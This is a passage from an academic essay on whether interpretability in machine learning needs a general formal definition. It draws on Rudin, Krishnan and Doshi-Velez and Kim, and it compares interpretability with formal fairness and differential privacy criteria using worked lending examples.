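Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, see no need to search for one best definition. Their first principle is that an interpretable model obeys constraints that make it easier to understand, and that these constraints can differ dramatically between domains. They leave the penalties and constraints to be chosen separately for each domain. They warn that a model trained this way may not be interpretable enough to use, and that finding the right constraints may take several rounds of work with experts.

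Their main example is sparsity, which is usually part of what people mean by interpretability in tables of data, where each column means something, but generally not in photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They compare this variety to the many measures of predictive performance, which researchers choose from to suit the problem without expecting a complete list.

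The comparison fits only partly. A lender that counts missed defaulters instead of wrongful refusals has chosen which mistakes matter more, and either count directly measures some mistakes. But if the lender limits features instead of tree depth, it is guessing which limit will help the officer, and it may guess wrong. Rudin and colleagues say that a measure is worth including if it helps with the problem at hand, and a formal link would establish whether it does.

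The principle may also change less between tables and photographs than the contrast suggests. A pixel is not a cognitive chunk for anyone, but "red bill" might be, so one could keep the principle "few chunks" in both domains and change only what counts as a chunk. Panousis and Marcos's results with bird classifiers suggest that this would not be enough, because people's trust depended on whether the listed concepts were in the picture, and sparsity had no further effect.

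A domain is not always the right unit either, since a refused loan applicant and a lender's compliance officer need different explanations. Domain knowledge is still valuable, sometimes for reasons unrelated to understanding a model. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, which may need more than 130 inputs. Typing errors in those inputs can affect the result, and the tool does not seem more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables. A court could prefer the small tree because it has fewer inputs to mistype, whether or not the judge understands it.

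### Pursuing the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether anyone needs a general notion of interpretability. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are hard to use in solving the problems that made people demand interpretability. Replacing the word with "understandable" makes it no clearer, as a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. People want interpretability for further ends, such as avoiding discrimination, and they can often pursue these ends directly. For example, a compliance officer can check for sex discrimination by rerunning a model with the applicant's recorded sex changed.

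Others have reached similar views from different starting points. *EIS II*, a forum post by someone who works on interpretability, calls it "a means to an end" and warns against favouring an elaborate method when a simple one works better. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem in so far as it may prevent the model from working well on new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it. Careful testing can address the first problem without any explanation of the model.

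Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incomplete objectives is the best answer to Krishnan. An aim has to be stated before it can be pursued directly, and they want explanations for cases where nobody has managed to state it. The officer, for example, can test for sex because someone thought to do so. Sometimes understanding is itself the aim, as for a physicist who wants to know why planets follow Kepler's laws.

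However, this answer creates a difficulty, because a formal link has to specify the task. If someone can specify the task fully, a direct test may be available and the link matters less. The link would be most useful for tasks that nobody can specify, but it seems impossible to state one for them.

Experiments can partly solve this problem. Researchers can plant many kinds of faults in a set of models, tell participants only to look for anything wrong, and record how often they find the faults. This makes the task "notice a fault that nobody warned you about" precise enough for a statistical link. Applying the result to faults the researchers never imagined still requires assuming that those faults resemble the planted ones, which no experiment can fully justify.

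### Why privacy can be proved

Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed to fairness and privacy as fields where formal criteria had led rigorous work to flourish. Researchers in both fields formalised their criteria without finding one definition that suits everyone.

Research on algorithmic fairness uses several formal definitions that can conflict. Equalised odds requires a model to make errors at the same rates in every group, while predictive parity requires its flags to be right equally often in every group. Suppose that 50 of 100 borrowers in one group will default and 20 of 100 in another, and that in both groups a model flags 80% of the defaulters and 20% of the others. The model satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same in both groups. It fails predictive parity because 40 of its 50 flags are right in the first group, or 80%, but only 16 of 32 in the second, or 50%.

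Grote and Buchholz report that, since a 2016 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, the standard view has been that no model can satisfy both definitions at once. They add that in 2023 Beigang argued the definitions are compatible when modified with methods from causal inference. The dispute has been productive without a universal definition, which is encouraging for formal links defined separately for each user and task.

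Fairness researchers have one advantage because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant whether or not anyone understands the model. Counting wrongful refusals therefore measures part of what matters for fairness, but the number of features on a card matters for interpretability only through its effect on a reader.

Differential privacy, the best-known formal privacy criterion, limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. A procedure M that involves chance satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

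Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

Suppose a survey asks borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment. Each borrower secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. Otherwise the borrower tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone who has not does so with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a borrower is equally likely to have missed a payment or not, an observer who knows only that and the borrower's answer will guess correctly at most 75% of the time.

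A privacy guarantee limits what any observer can achieve, whatever their skill or computing power, because all observers work from the same answer. The limit depends only on how much information that answer contains, so proving it requires no study of people. Choosing ε still requires human judgment, because no proof can establish that 75% is safe enough.

An interpretability guarantee has to state a minimum that a particular user will achieve, and the presence of the information does not ensure that the user will extract it. Slack and colleagues' worksheets contained everything needed to work out the output of a small logistic regression, so an ideal reader would have scored 100%. The participants scored 64%, a figure that no analysis of the regression alone could have produced.

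Researchers can prove upper limits on interpretability that hold for all users. If two models produce the same explanation, nobody who sees only the explanation can tell which model it came from. The list of the two largest Shapley values for the refused applicant is identical whether or not the lender has a hidden rule against women. If the rule is as likely to exist as not, every compliance officer who relies on that list will be right half the time. Researchers can therefore prove for every reader the harm that a short explanation does by leaving something out, but they have to measure any benefit from its shortness with particular readers on particular tasks.
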